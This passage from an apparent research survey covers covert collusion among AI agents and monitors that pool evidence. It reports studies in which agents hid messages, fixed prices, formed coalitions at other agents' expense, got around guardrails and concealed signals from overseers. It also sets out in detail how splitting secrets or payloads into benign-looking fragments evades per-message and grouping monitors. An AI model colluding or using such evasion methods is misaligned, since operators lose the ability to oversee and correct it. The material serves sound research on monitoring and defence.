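Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector gives each channel a suspicion score that rises by 0.05 standard deviations for each hidden bit. Four agents use secret sharing to split a 40-bit secret so that the receiver needs all four shares. Each share must be at least as long as the secret, so each agent hides 40 bits and raises its channel's score by 40 × 0.05 = 2.0 standard deviations. A single agent hiding the whole secret in one channel would raise that channel's score by the same amount.

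With a 1% false-alarm rate, the alarm goes off at 2.33 standard deviations above the honest average. A channel that carries a share scores 2.0 standard deviations above that average, on average, so random variation takes it over the threshold about 37% of the time. A cross-channel monitor can add up the four scores. The total rises by 8.0, but its random variation is only √4 = 2 times that of a single score, so the pooled rise is 4.0 standard deviations. This is enough to catch the group about 95% of the time.

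| What the monitor does | Rise in score | Catch rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Judges one channel that carries the whole secret | 2.0 | 37% |
| Judges one channel that carries one share | 2.0 | 37% |
| Judges four channels separately and reacts to any alarm | 2.0 each | 61% |
| Adds the scores of all four channels | 4.0 | 95% |

In the third row, each of the four checks needs a stricter threshold, because the overall chance of a false alarm would otherwise be about 4%. Four local monitors still do better than one, but much worse than a monitor that adds their scores. A channel that scores 1.9 sets off no alarm by itself, so local monitors that report only alarms discard its score.

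The calculation assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, that errors on different channels are independent and that doubling the hidden bits doubles the rise in score. Independence is doubtful when agents use the same model for the same task, since their honest messages may be odd in the same ways. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.5, the pooled catch rate falls from 95% to about 58%. Halving the trace, so that each bit raises the score by 0.025 instead of 0.05, has a larger effect. The catch rate is then 37% for all four channels together and 9% for one channel.

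The operator also needs to know which channels to group. If the monitor adds the scores of 100 channels and only four carry shares, the total still rises by 8.0, but its random variation is ten times that of one score. The catch rate is then about 6%, worse than checking one of those four channels alone. One possible approach is to group channels that lead to the same agent, since some agent has to collect the shares.

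Splitting also limits how long the secret can be. If the agents accept a pooled rise of 2.0, they can hide a 40-bit secret in one channel, but only a 20-bit secret split into four shares or a 4-bit secret split into 100. The total amount of data they can hide grows with the square root of the number of channels, as Ker's law predicts, but the total length of the shares grows in proportion to the number of channels, because each share is as long as the secret. Perfect secret sharing therefore makes the agents easier to notice when a monitor pools its scores. Krawczyk's shorter shares avoid most of this extra volume for long documents, though a long document also leaves much more hidden data to detect.

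### Exceptions to the square-root law

More recent experiments have found that the safe amount can grow faster than the square root. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, again used photographs, this time 75,000 of them, and modern detectors, most of them neural networks. Their measure of pooled evidence adds the squares of the shifts in the individual scores:

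Δ² = (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²) ÷ σ²

Here *s* is the shift that hidden data causes in one picture's score, and σ is the standard deviation of the score's random error. In the worked example, each of the four shifts is 2.0, so Δ² is 4 × 2.0² = 16 and Δ is 4.0, as before. The formula applies to the best possible pooling of independent scores, which requires the monitor to know how large a shift to expect in each picture.

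Dworetzky and Fridrich simulated the detectors' scores for sets of 16 to 4,096 pictures. For each set size, they searched for the largest amount of hidden data that kept the monitor's average error rate at 20%. The number of pictures grows 256-fold over that range, so under the square-root law the safe amount would grow 16-fold. When the sender had the same detector as the monitor, the safe amount grew roughly 80- to 110-fold, in proportion to the number of pictures raised to a power between 0.79 and 0.85.

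This happens because a detector hardly reacts to hidden data in some pictures, and a sender with a copy of the detector can find out which ones. Ker's proof assumes that all pictures are equally good covers, so the result doesn't contradict it. But the result shows that an operator can't rely on the square-root law if some covers are much safer for the sender than others.

The monitor did better when the sender had a different detector. The exponent usually fell, to as low as 0.13, and it could fall even when the sender's detector was the better of the two. Dworetzky and Fridrich conclude that a monitor should keep its detector secret and make sure it differs from the sender's. This may matter for AI agents, because an operator that uses one model as both agent and monitor gives the agent a good idea of what the monitor will flag.

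In *Explaining the Bag Gain in Batch Steganography* (2023), Dworetzky and Fridrich study a pattern that earlier experiments had found under many conditions. When the sender hides data at a fixed rate per picture, pooled detection at first gets less accurate as the number of pictures grows, so a few pictures can be harder to judge together than one picture filled at the same rate.

A monitor of AI agents would also not know in advance how many messages carry hidden data, or how much. Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich (2025), in *Transformers for Pooled Steganalysis*, dealt with this problem by training a neural network to combine a detector's scores for any number of covers into one verdict on the set. The network was more accurate than earlier pooling methods, including when the size of the set and the amount of hidden data varied.

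### From photographs to agents' messages

All of these pooling experiments used images. Agents mostly exchange text, code and tool calls, so the exponents and catch rates may not carry over. The basic arithmetic does carry over, because it depends on the scores and not on the kind of object scored, but a monitor first needs a detector whose errors on honest messages average out to zero.

Ker found that even a tiny systematic error ruins pooled detection. On the 14,000 photographs, the detector overestimated the hidden data by an average of 0.018% of capacity. On some other types of picture, such as colour photographs that had never been compressed, the error was 0.5% or more. With a 0.5% error, a collection containing no hidden data looks exactly like one in which every picture is filled to 0.5% of capacity. Pooling more pictures makes this worse, because it shrinks the random errors but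 leaves the systematic one.

The same thing could happen to an honest agent with an unusual style. Suppose its reports score 0.1 standard deviations above average because they contain many product codes. One report raises hardly any suspicion. But if a monitor pools 1,000 of them, their average score is 3.2 standard errors too high, and a threshold that should give 1% false alarms flags this agent about 80% of the time. Ker solved this by adjusting the detector on innocent covers of the same type. For agents, that would mean comparing each agent with its own past messages or with honest agents that do the same job.

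Some evidence suggests that this kind of comparison helps detect hidden messages in text. In *UP4LS*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) built profiles of social-media users from attributes such as writing habits, and gave existing text detectors these profiles along with the text. The detectors became more accurate, especially when only a few of the texts contained hidden messages. But using a profile as background for judging a text is different from adding up suspicion over many texts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* still describes the standard task as judging a single text.

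The test by Pandey and colleagues with sixteen messages is closer to pooled detection. If the scores were normal and independent, pooling them would multiply the gap between guilty and innocent scores by √16 = 4, raising the informed monitor's AUROC from 0.645 to about 0.93. The monitor reached 0.972, so in this case the evidence added up slightly faster than the formula predicts. Pooling helped only the monitor that knew the selection rule, because it can't amplify a signal that the detector doesn't pick up.

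## Experiments on whether agents collude and hide messages

The arithmetic of shares and suspicion scores matters only if agents collude. Researchers can test whether agents are able to hide a message by telling them to do it. To test whether agents tend to collude, they give them an ordinary task and watch what they do. The results can differ, since a model that encrypts a file on request may never do so unasked. Many experiments fall between these two kinds, giving agents a motive or a private channel without telling them to collude.

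### Early tests of ability

Motwani and colleagues call collusion secret when agents use steganography to communicate through channels that look innocent. They tested GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the separate skills that steganography requires. GPT-4 could convert text to and from Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, 92% of the time. It succeeded 54% of the time with a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It could encrypt a message with a shared key only when it could write and run code.

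GPT-4 was mostly unable to hide messages perfectly. It could match hidden messages to innocent texts without changing the texts' statistics for up to about ten options, but it managed the most efficient kind of matching only for two.

Motwani and colleagues also tested whole conversations, in which a sender tried to pass a hidden message to a receiver by altering ordinary text while an overseer model monitored them. Pairs of GPT-4 models passed the message without alerting the overseer about 26% of the time. Larger models generally did better on the individual skills, sometimes with sudden jumps. Results from the conversations also suggested that as models improve, colluders might evade an overseer of equal ability more often. The researchers still concluded that models of the time lacked the skills for advanced steganography, and that monitoring plus standard security measures would probably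 contain the risk.

One of their case studies is closer to a test of tendency. GPT-4 had inside information about a company, several instructions not to share it and a warning that an overseer was reading its output. It refused to advise a user about the company until the user supplied shared knowledge that the overseer supposedly lacked and that could serve as a code. It then passed on the information. The demonstration was qualitative, so it gives no rate, and GPT-4's partner was a human who supplied the code. The case study does suggest that GPT-4's refusals depended partly on whether it expected to be caught.

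The 2024 conclusion about ability is out of date. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents with ordinary tools can build hidden channels that a monitor reading their messages can't detect. It also found that the main obstacle is now agreeing on a common scheme.

### Hidden signals from a badly specified reward

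Motwani and colleagues found some early evidence that models could learn a code by themselves if training rewarded it. Mathew and colleagues (2024) then showed that hidden signalling can emerge when nobody intends it. According to *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, this signalling arose from badly specified rewards, which agents could earn through behaviour the designer didn't want, and it could survive a monitor that paraphrased the messages.

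*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the experiment in which the acting models, which exchanged the messages, did not change. Separate learner models read batches of labelled results and rewrote the instructions that the acting models followed. The pressure to collude therefore came from the repeated rewriting, and the acting models needed no plan of their own.

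An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose one model summarises customer complaints and another decides where to send them. The summary must not reveal whether the customer is wealthy, but the pair scores a point whenever the second model's decision matches whether the customer is wealthy. If half of the customers are wealthy, the second model starts out right 50% of the time. Suppose also that the first model happens to write "promptly" in 60% of its summaries for wealthy customers and 40% of the others. If the second model relies on this word, it is right 60% of the time. A learner that compares high-scoring batches with low-scoring ones may detect the pattern and tell the first model to use the word more consistently, which raises the score without any instruction mentioning a code.

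This result supports Motwani and colleagues' argument that a reward can lead agents to collude secretly without any intent to deceive. But the experiment was designed to include such a reward, so it doesn't show how often real training contains one. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* also points out that both early studies used simpler settings than the ones current agents work in, with tools and over many sessions.

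### Agreeing on a scheme

A sender and a receiver can both be skilled at steganography and still fail to communicate. If the sender hides bits in the order of a list and the receiver looks for them in the punctuation, the receiver won't find the message. In Motwani and colleagues' analysis, even the simplest methods require both sides to know which symbols are used, how the sender encodes a message in them and how the receiver decodes it. The perfectly secure method also requires both sides to have the same one-time pad (a long random key) and to use the same setting for how randomly the model picks its words.

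Agents can't discuss these choices openly if a monitor reads the discussion. Each can try to guess what the other will choose, which works best if there is a Schelling point, an option that stands out so clearly that people pick it without talking. Two copies of GPT-4 chose the same simple coding scheme about 56% of the time, the same complex scheme 16% of the time, and the same scheme written as computer code 22% of the time.

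Those figures are for pairs, and secret sharing may need many more agents to agree. Suppose that every agent chooses independently, with the same probabilities. If two agents agree with probability *c*, the probability that *n* agents all agree is at most:

*c*^(*n*/2)

Groups come close to this limit when one scheme is popular and the remaining choices are scattered. Applied to GPT-4's results for pairs, the formula gives these upper limits:

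| Number of agents | Simple scheme | Complex scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (measured) | 56% | 16% |
| 3 | 42% | 6% |
| 5 | 23% | 1% |
| 10 | 6% | 0.01% |

Newer models may agree more often than GPT-4 did, but agreement still becomes less likely with each extra agent unless the agents can learn from each other's choices or start with common instructions.

In secret sharing, the agents must all choose the same prime and threshold, but each must choose a different point on the line. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, so they may be bad at choosing different points. Even if five agents each pick one of five points at random, the chance that they all pick different ones is only about 4%.

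Their points must also lie on the same line. In the worked example with the prime 11, the secret was 7 and the slope was 4, so the first share was 0. Suppose a second agent also knows the secret but picks its own random slope of 5. Its share at position 3 is 7 + 15 = 22, which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 11. Both agents did the arithmetic correctly, but they used different slopes, so a receiver that joins these two points gets a flat line and concludes that the secret is 0.

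One agent can avoid this problem by computing every share and handing them out, like the owner of the secret in Shamir's scheme. It must then send each of the other agents a share and instructions for using it, and a monitor may notice any of these messages. The agent could instead send all the shares to the receiver itself, in separate messages. It would then need an agreement only with the receiver, and would still defeat a monitor that reads one message at a time. But a monitor that reads the agent's whole record would have every share.

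Larger groups also give a plan more chances to fail. If each of five agents independently does its part with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends nothing, a scheme that needs all five shares succeeds 59% of the time. A scheme that needs any three succeeds 99% of the time, but a monitor also needs only three shares to recover the message.

Dineen and colleagues found that some pairs of agents with no prior agreement could develop private meanings for ordinary messages while working on a shared task, even when their instructions forbade it.

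### Collusion in plain language

Agents don't need a hidden code to collude if they can talk to each other. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated metals market.

In each session, five buyers and five sellers traded for 30 rounds. Each lot of metal cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. The agents had instructions to maximize their companies' profits. In most sessions, each seller could send one message per round to the other sellers, and the prompt did not suggest using it to fix prices. Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to take the channel as a hint to do so anyway.

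Agrawal and colleagues ran ten sessions with messages between sellers and ten without, using GPT-4.1 for the agents. An AI evaluator read the sellers' private reasoning, but not their messages, and scored it for signs of coordination. The scores were significantly higher when the sellers could message each other. In further sessions, they added an overseer that read the messages, a note in which the chief executive threatened to decommission agents with low profit margins, or both.

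| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and threat | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and threat | $96.16 | $450 |

The evidence that messages alone raised trade prices is weak. The difference is under $3, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap ($86.18 to $89.69 without messages and $88.06 to $92.87 with them). The sellers asked for more when they could talk, and their asking prices drew closer together over time. But they seem to have lost many sales by asking too much. The averages imply very roughly 43 trades per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150.

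The threat had a much clearer effect on prices, and adding the overseer hardly reduced it. However, high prices under threat need not mean collusion. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that each seller may simply have become less willing to lower its price. Coordination scores were also very high from the start of these sessions, which suggests collusion, but the scores were based on the agents' reasoning, and all the agents had the same threat in their prompts.

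Without the threat, the overseer reduced coordination. If it gave the sellers' messages its highest collusion score, it limited all their later messages to five characters each. Some sellers kept sending single symbols that looked like price signals, and one planned a message that would sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing". Oversight can therefore reduce collusion while giving the remaining colluders a reason to be less open. However, the symbols were not well hidden, and sellers' prices varied more after the limit took effect.

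GPT-4.1 sellers also coordinated more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, who made more concessions to buyers. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* reports a smaller auction with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. The prompts included instructions for sending messages and the option to stay silent, but cartels formed with every model tested.

Unlike buyers and sellers, a company's agents normally share one goal. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the University of Virginia and institutes in Tübingen, looked for collusion among agents that were supposed to cooperate. They built simulated workplaces in which agents scheduled meetings, assigned software jobs or transferred hospital patients. A formula scored every possible combination of the agents' choices, so the researchers could calculate how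 much each agent lost by not making a better choice, which they call its regret.

The researchers gave two of the agents a private channel and compared the results with runs in which all the agents used one public channel. They measured collusion in two ways. The first, coalition advantage, is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's average regret, so it rises when the pair does better at the others' expense. The second was a 0-to-5 score that an AI judge gave to the agents' messages. Each of nineteen models took part in "unprompted" runs, with only the ordinary cooperative instructions, and in "prompted" runs, where the pair was told to maximise its own joint reward.

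| Measure | Models, unprompted | Models, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Judge's score rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The prompted results are good evidence that the models can collude. If the private channel made no difference and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise for at least 15 of 19 models only about 1% of the time. The unprompted results are much less convincing, because a rise for at least 11 of 19 would happen by chance about 32% of the time. This count ignores the size of each change, and it doesn't establish that most models tend to collude when given a private channel.

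The messages could also have an innocent explanation. In one unprompted example, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests they avoid duplicating work. In a prompted example, an agent proposes nudging the others into the heavy work so that the pair can avoid it. Two agents with an extra channel may do better simply because they can plan more, and Nakamura and colleagues say they can't fully separate the effects of secrecy and extra communication.

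The researchers also found that agents' messages and actions often didn't match. Some agents agreed to collude but then made choices that didn't help the pair, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". In other cases, the pair gained an advantage without sending suspicious messages. A monitor that reads only messages would flag the first case and miss the second.

A colluding pair's position among the agents affected what it could achieve. In the hospital simulation, colluding groups that included the agent in charge of shared resources could usually favour themselves while keeping the hospital's overall performance close to normal. Colluding groups of ordinary departments had less success. An operator watching only the overall result would therefore have missed some of the most effective collusion. Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records each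 significantly reduced collusion.

Emergence AI, a company that develops AI for businesses, let agents interact for longer. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the company ran eight simulations and that agents easily teamed up to get around safety restrictions. 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's coverage, appears to describe the same study but reports seven simulated worlds. The worlds began identical and ran for 16 days, each with different AI agents, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The researchers then introduced shocks such as phishing attacks and false information. According to the summary, the agents gave in to social pressure, tried to conceal their activities and developed a language that human observers found hard to follow.

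The hard-to-follow language is the finding most relevant to hidden messages, but it may not have been a deliberate code. Agents that interact for days could drift into private shorthand for convenience. Observers also noticed it. Each set of agents had only one world, so a difference between models could be due to chance, and the company chose the shocks itself. The simulations show that agents can behave in these ways under pressure, but not how often they would in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) likewise describes considerable uncertainty about how agents will interact at scale.

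### No direct test of secret sharing

Literature searches found no published experiment in which AI agents used threshold secret sharing against monitors, though existing studies cover parts of the problem. Motwani and colleagues tested hidden messages between a sender and a receiver. Mathew and colleagues also used sender-receiver pairs on a single channel, according to Nakamura and colleagues. The market sellers worked in a larger group, but none had to combine pieces of a message.

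These studies therefore can't show how reliably agents would carry out such a scheme. Errors do more damage to shares than to ordinary hints. In the worked example, if the third share arrives as 9 instead of 8, the receiver gets 1 instead of 7 and can't tell from the result that it is wrong. An agent with a code tool could easily do the arithmetic, but it would also have to keep every digit intact while hiding the share in a natural-looking report.

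The experiments also don't show how much splitting would help agents in practice, which depends on how well real agents hide their shares. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give the same agents the same secret and tell them to send it whole in some runs and split it in others. They would also need runs in which the agents behave honestly, to set the false-alarm rate, and would have to score every run with both local and cross-channel monitors.

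There is even less evidence on whether agents tend to split hidden messages. The sellers discussed prices openly when nobody was watching, and some switched to short symbols when an overseer limited their messages. Agents have a reason to use secret sharing only if they believe that a monitor reads their messages and judges each one separately. An experiment to test whether they tend to use it would have to let them discover how the monitor works for themselves, give them something to gain from a hidden message, and never mention splitting.

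## Tests of monitors against split payloads

The most direct experiments on splitting divide harmful code or harmful tasks into pieces and test whether a monitor that judges the pieces separately misses harm that a monitor with a wider view would catch. Unlike shares in Shamir's secret sharing scheme, these pieces are not guaranteed to hide the whole, and a monitor can read some of them in full.

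### Why a stronger local monitor doesn't help

Hu and Wang studied a harmful program that reaches its destination in fragments. Their bound on the gap between catch rate and false-alarm rate, explained earlier, holds for every monitor that judges one fragment at a time, so a more powerful classifier with the same view can't exceed it. They also derive a limit on AUROC from the total variation distance between benign and harmful fragments:

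AUROC ≤ ½ + distance − ½ × distance²

With a distance of 0.1, no local monitor can score above 0.595. By the same formula, a score of 0.82 means the distance is at least 0.40. A score near 0.5 doesn't show that the distance is small, because a different monitor with the same view might do better.

Checking each fragment separately and reacting to any alarm hardly helps. Suppose there are three fragments, each check has a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the distance for each fragment is 0.02. Hu and Wang's second bound limits the catch rate to 3 × (1% + 2%) = 9%, with up to 3% false alarms. The bound doesn't apply to a monitor that scores the fragments together, because sets of fragments can differ much more than single fragments do. The odd-or-even scheme is the extreme case, since its three bits together fully reveal the message but any two give no information about it.

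### What the local monitors missed

A high score on an existing benchmark doesn't show that a monitor can recognise an attack. On R-Judge, a public set of agent records, Hu and Wang found that a classifier using only the length of each record reached an AUROC of 0.940, nearly matching one that used the content. The length-only classifier did no better than chance when the attacks had the same length as the benign records.

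They therefore built a test in which the final program stayed the same and only the clues visible in each fragment changed. A taint monitor, which traces data from untrusted sources to sensitive actions, scored 1.000 when it could follow that path and 0.500 when it could not. A statistical monitor that read one fragment at a time scored between 0.86 and 1.00 when the fragments contained odd-looking text, but only 0.60 when they read most naturally. On attacks of that last kind, it caught 2% to 3% with a false-alarm rate of 10%, which is fewer than it would have caught by flagging fragments at random at the same rate.

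Hu and Wang repeated the comparison on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. AgentDojo includes a trained neural detector, which is a stronger monitor than their statistical one.

| Fragments | What the monitor judged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Simply split | Each fragment separately | 0.82–0.84 |
| Benign-looking | Each fragment separately | about 0.50 |
| Benign-looking | The fragments joined into one text | about 0.50 |
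| Benign-looking | How the fragments fit together | 1.000 |

Simple splitting left enough clues for the detector to find. The benign-looking fragments left almost none, with an average suspicion score of 0.046, compared with 0.049 for real benign tool outputs. Joining them gave the detector a longer text but no more clues. The last monitor instead tested whether the fragments could be grouped and ordered into a single object. Its perfect score shows that the set of fragments contained the evidence. But the test looks for exactly the structure that these attacks have, so the score doesn't show that an operator would have thought to test for it.

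### A monitor trained only on benign traffic

Hu and Wang tested a monitor that an operator could use with plenty of ordinary traffic but no examples of the attack. It joins the agents' reports and measures seven features of the combined text, such as how many code-like words it contains and whether parts of it form a valid program. It then flags whatever differs most from ordinary traffic. Its average AUROC across four versions of the attack was 0.874.

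That ranking was not good enough for reliable alarms. The monitor caught 6% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, 25% at a 5% rate and 36% at a 10% rate. A version of the monitor trained on other variants of the attack caught every attack at all three rates.

The result also doesn't prove that a monitor needs the joined text, because a simple check for code in each fragment scored 1.000 in this test. That check worked because these particular fragments contained readable code. The statistical monitor that read single fragments scored about 0.48 because it measured the wrong features. The AgentDojo results are better evidence that a monitor can fail because it sees only single fragments.

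The benign-only monitor depended almost entirely on code-like words. Without that feature, its AUROC dropped to 0.465. A related monitor that measured code structure had an AUROC of 0.090 when the benign traffic included real programming work, meaning that it rated the innocent case as more suspicious than the attack in about 91% of pairs. A stricter version of the benign-only monitor scored 0.956 on harmful code but 0.406 on a harmful instruction in ordinary language. Colluding agents that pass on a password or a plan would leave no code for such a monitor to find.

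### Why full records still failed

Hu and Wang also ran whole attacks on four open-weight models, 50 times each. With no monitor, the attacks succeeded in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, and local monitors made no difference when the fragments looked benign. A gate that decoded the assembled fragments before the last agent could run them stopped every attack, though zero successes in 50 runs per model is still consistent with a true success rate of up to 7%. The researchers had also programmed the gate for the family of encodings used, so they treat its result as the best a monitor could achieve, not as a deployable defence.

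The results for one of the models, Qwen2.5-14B, separate the effect of seeing all the fragments from the effect of decoding them:

| What the monitor had | Attacks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| One fragment at a time | 0 |
| All fragments, still encoded | 0 |
| All fragments and decoders for common formats | 0 |
| All fragments and an AI model's guesses at the hidden content | 6 |
| The full record, read by the trained neural detector | 10 |
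| All fragments, correctly decoded | 50 |

The second monitor received the whole program, but it measured how much the text looked like code, and the encoded text didn't look like code. The text scored 0.013, well below the alarm threshold of 0.061. Hu and Wang say the monitor lacked the right representation, meaning the form in which the harm becomes visible. They found the same pattern with a second published encoding, where monitors without the decoder blocked none of 50 attacks and the gate blocked all 50.

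DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the AI model in the fourth row, was better at noticing attacks than at reconstructing them. It judged 76% of the attack records and 34% of the benign ones suspicious. By Hu and Wang's bound, that gap suggests a distance of about 0.42 between the two kinds of record, so the undecoded text contained usable evidence. But a false-alarm rate of 34% is far too high for routine use. The model's reconstructions separated attacks from benign records barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.521.

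These experiments are small. The main ones used three fragments and one type of payload, a program that steals credentials. Another test varied the number of fragments from two to ten, and the decoding gate caught every attack. With two, three and five fragments, the per-fragment monitor had an AUROC of 0, meaning it scored every attack as less suspicious than every benign case. Flagging low scores instead of high ones would have separated the two groups perfectly, so these fragments still differed from benign traffic. With ten fragments, the per-fragment monitor caught 90% of attacks, so splitting a payload more finely doesn't always make it harder to detect.

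### When more history helps

A longer record helps more when the monitor can read every piece. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on 582 conversations in which a user split a harmful task into harmless-looking requests to one agent, and on 583 benign conversations. A monitor that read only the agent's current message had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for one that read the whole conversation so far. At a false-alarm rate of up to 10%, they caught 78% and 96% of the harmful conversations, respectively.

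But the alarms often came at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as well timed if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the step that achieved the user's goal. The monitor with the full history raised a well-timed alarm in only 17% of harmful conversations, and the best monitor did so in about half. Nearly all the badly timed alarms were early, often because the monitor reacted to preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An operator who acted on these early alarms would sometimes interrupt an agent before it had done anything wrong.

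Evidence of an attack can also be hard to find in a long record. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three ways of showing a monitor 26 attacks, each spread over many sessions. The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged one session at a time, the full log, or up to 50 messages that a separate program had ranked as most unusual. Each attack appeared in an easier set and in a harder set, where individual sessions looked more innocent. The benchmark also included 14 innocent cases that resembled attacks.

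| What the model read | Caught, easier set | Caught, harder set | False alarms on innocent lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The full logs weren't too long for the model, since even the longest filled only 15% of its context window. Azarafrooz concludes that the benign messages diluted the evidence. In the harder set, the monitor caught six attacks when it read the sessions separately but missed them when it read the full log.

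The results suggest that the selected messages work better than the full log, but the sample is small. In the harder set, the model caught eight attacks with only one of the two methods, seven of them with the selected messages. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time. The model also had different instructions for each method. Azarafrooz works for a company, Intrinsec AI, and tested only one family of models.

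One of the 26 scenarios was tacit collusion between several agents. The monitor missed it in both sets when it read the full log or the selected messages. When it read single sessions, it caught the collusion only in the easier set. According to Azarafrooz, the monitor failed because the coordination lay in the relations between agents, which no selection of user messages could show.

In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) likewise found that giving monitors memory or a complete transcript didn't reliably improve detection of covert coordination. Telling monitors what to look for helped most consistently when they could build up evidence over several messages.

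### Grouping similar activity across accounts

A large AI service can't show one monitor everything that all its users do, so it needs a way to pick out the few conversations that belong together, even if they come from different accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this while the agents are working. The test attacks were cybersecurity exercises that a supervising agent divided among other agents in separate conversations, as also happened in a misuse case Anthropic reported in 2025. A standard monitor, which judges one conversation at a time, caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

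The new monitor handles each request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The system compares this embedding with the average embedding of each existing group of conversations. It adds the conversation to the closest group, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
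4. Each group keeps its most suspicious conversations. The system calls for a closer look if the new request is suspicious by itself, or if the group has several suspicious conversations whose highest scores add up to enough.
5. A language model then reads the new request together with the most suspicious conversations in its group, and allows or refuses the request. Its instructions tell it to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one.

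Comparing a request with group averages takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. If 100,000 conversations formed 500 groups, for example, each new request would need 500 comparisons instead of 100,000. Adding up scores within a group is a form of pooled detection, but the system counts only the highest scores and bases its final decision on the content of the conversations.

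Brown and colleagues mixed the attacks into ordinary agent conversations and compared the new monitor with a standard one, using the small model GPT-4.1 mini as the judge in both. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a benign conversation as a false alarm if the monitor refused any request in it.

| Benign traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate |
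|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the harmful traffic | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times the harmful traffic | Grouping | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times the harmful traffic | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times the harmful traffic | Grouping | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times the harmful traffic | Grouping, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The standard monitor needed a false-alarm rate of 9.01% to match the catch rate in the last row. The more sensitive setting also reduced the researchers' measure of harmful steps before detection from 37.2 to 25.4, about 30%. Part of that reduction comes from catching more attacks rather than catching them earlier, because the measure counts the full length of a missed attack. The standard monitor in that comparison caught only 68.3% of attacks.

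The extra checks added almost no delay over the standard monitor for about 99% of requests, because these went only through the scoring and grouping steps. The rest had to wait for the language model to read the related conversations.

Brown and colleagues report that the grouping monitor's advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large. False alarms also become a bigger problem. In one of their examples, 272 harmful conversations were hidden among 27,200 benign ones. At a false-alarm rate of 4.30%, the monitor would refuse a request in about 1,170 benign conversations. On a real service, attacks could be much rarer than 1 in 100, in which case an even larger proportion of refusals would affect innocent users.

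Six testers with full access to the monitor then spent two months trying to defeat it, which led Brown and colleagues to change how it grouped and stored conversations. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, while extra text within one conversation helped only at first. This supports the idea that the gain came from combining accounts, not just from reading more text. Brown and colleagues say the monitor doesn't solve the problem, because a determined attacker can still hide evidence.

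### Would grouping find secret shares?

The grouping monitor works because parts of the same task tend to resemble each other. For example, parts of an attack on one computer system may mention the same files, tools or weaknesses, even if each request looks harmless. Brown and colleagues say the method needs repeated evidence that is related in meaning.

Shares of a secret need not be related in this way. If the threshold is four, any three shares are random numbers unrelated to the secret's subject. One could be hidden in a report on travel costs and another in a message about a software update. An embedding would probably reflect those subjects and put the two messages in different groups. In a simple model with 100 groups, where each of four cover messages is equally likely to land in any group, the chance that all four land in the same one is one in a million. If the agents all work on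 the same subject, their cover messages might end up in the same group, but so would honest messages about that subject.

Even in the right group, well-hidden shares might not get a closer look, because that requires suspicious scores. If they did, the language model would still have to find the numbers and combine them correctly. Hu and Wang's full-record monitors faced the same difficulty, since they had all the pieces but lacked the right method for decoding them. Undisguised shares would be easier to catch, because strings of random digits look alike whatever the secret is, and a system that grouped messages by format could bring them together.

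Grouping messages by the agent that receives them would keep the shares together even if their cover messages were about different subjects. An operator that runs all the agents could also inspect the receiving agent's tools. If that agent uses a program to combine the shares, the recovered secret may appear in the program's output, where a monitor could read it without knowing the scheme. This would resemble Hu and Wang's gate, which checked the payload after decoding and before use. Neither they nor Brown and colleagues tested it on secret shares.

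## Monitors that read agents' internals or test their reactions

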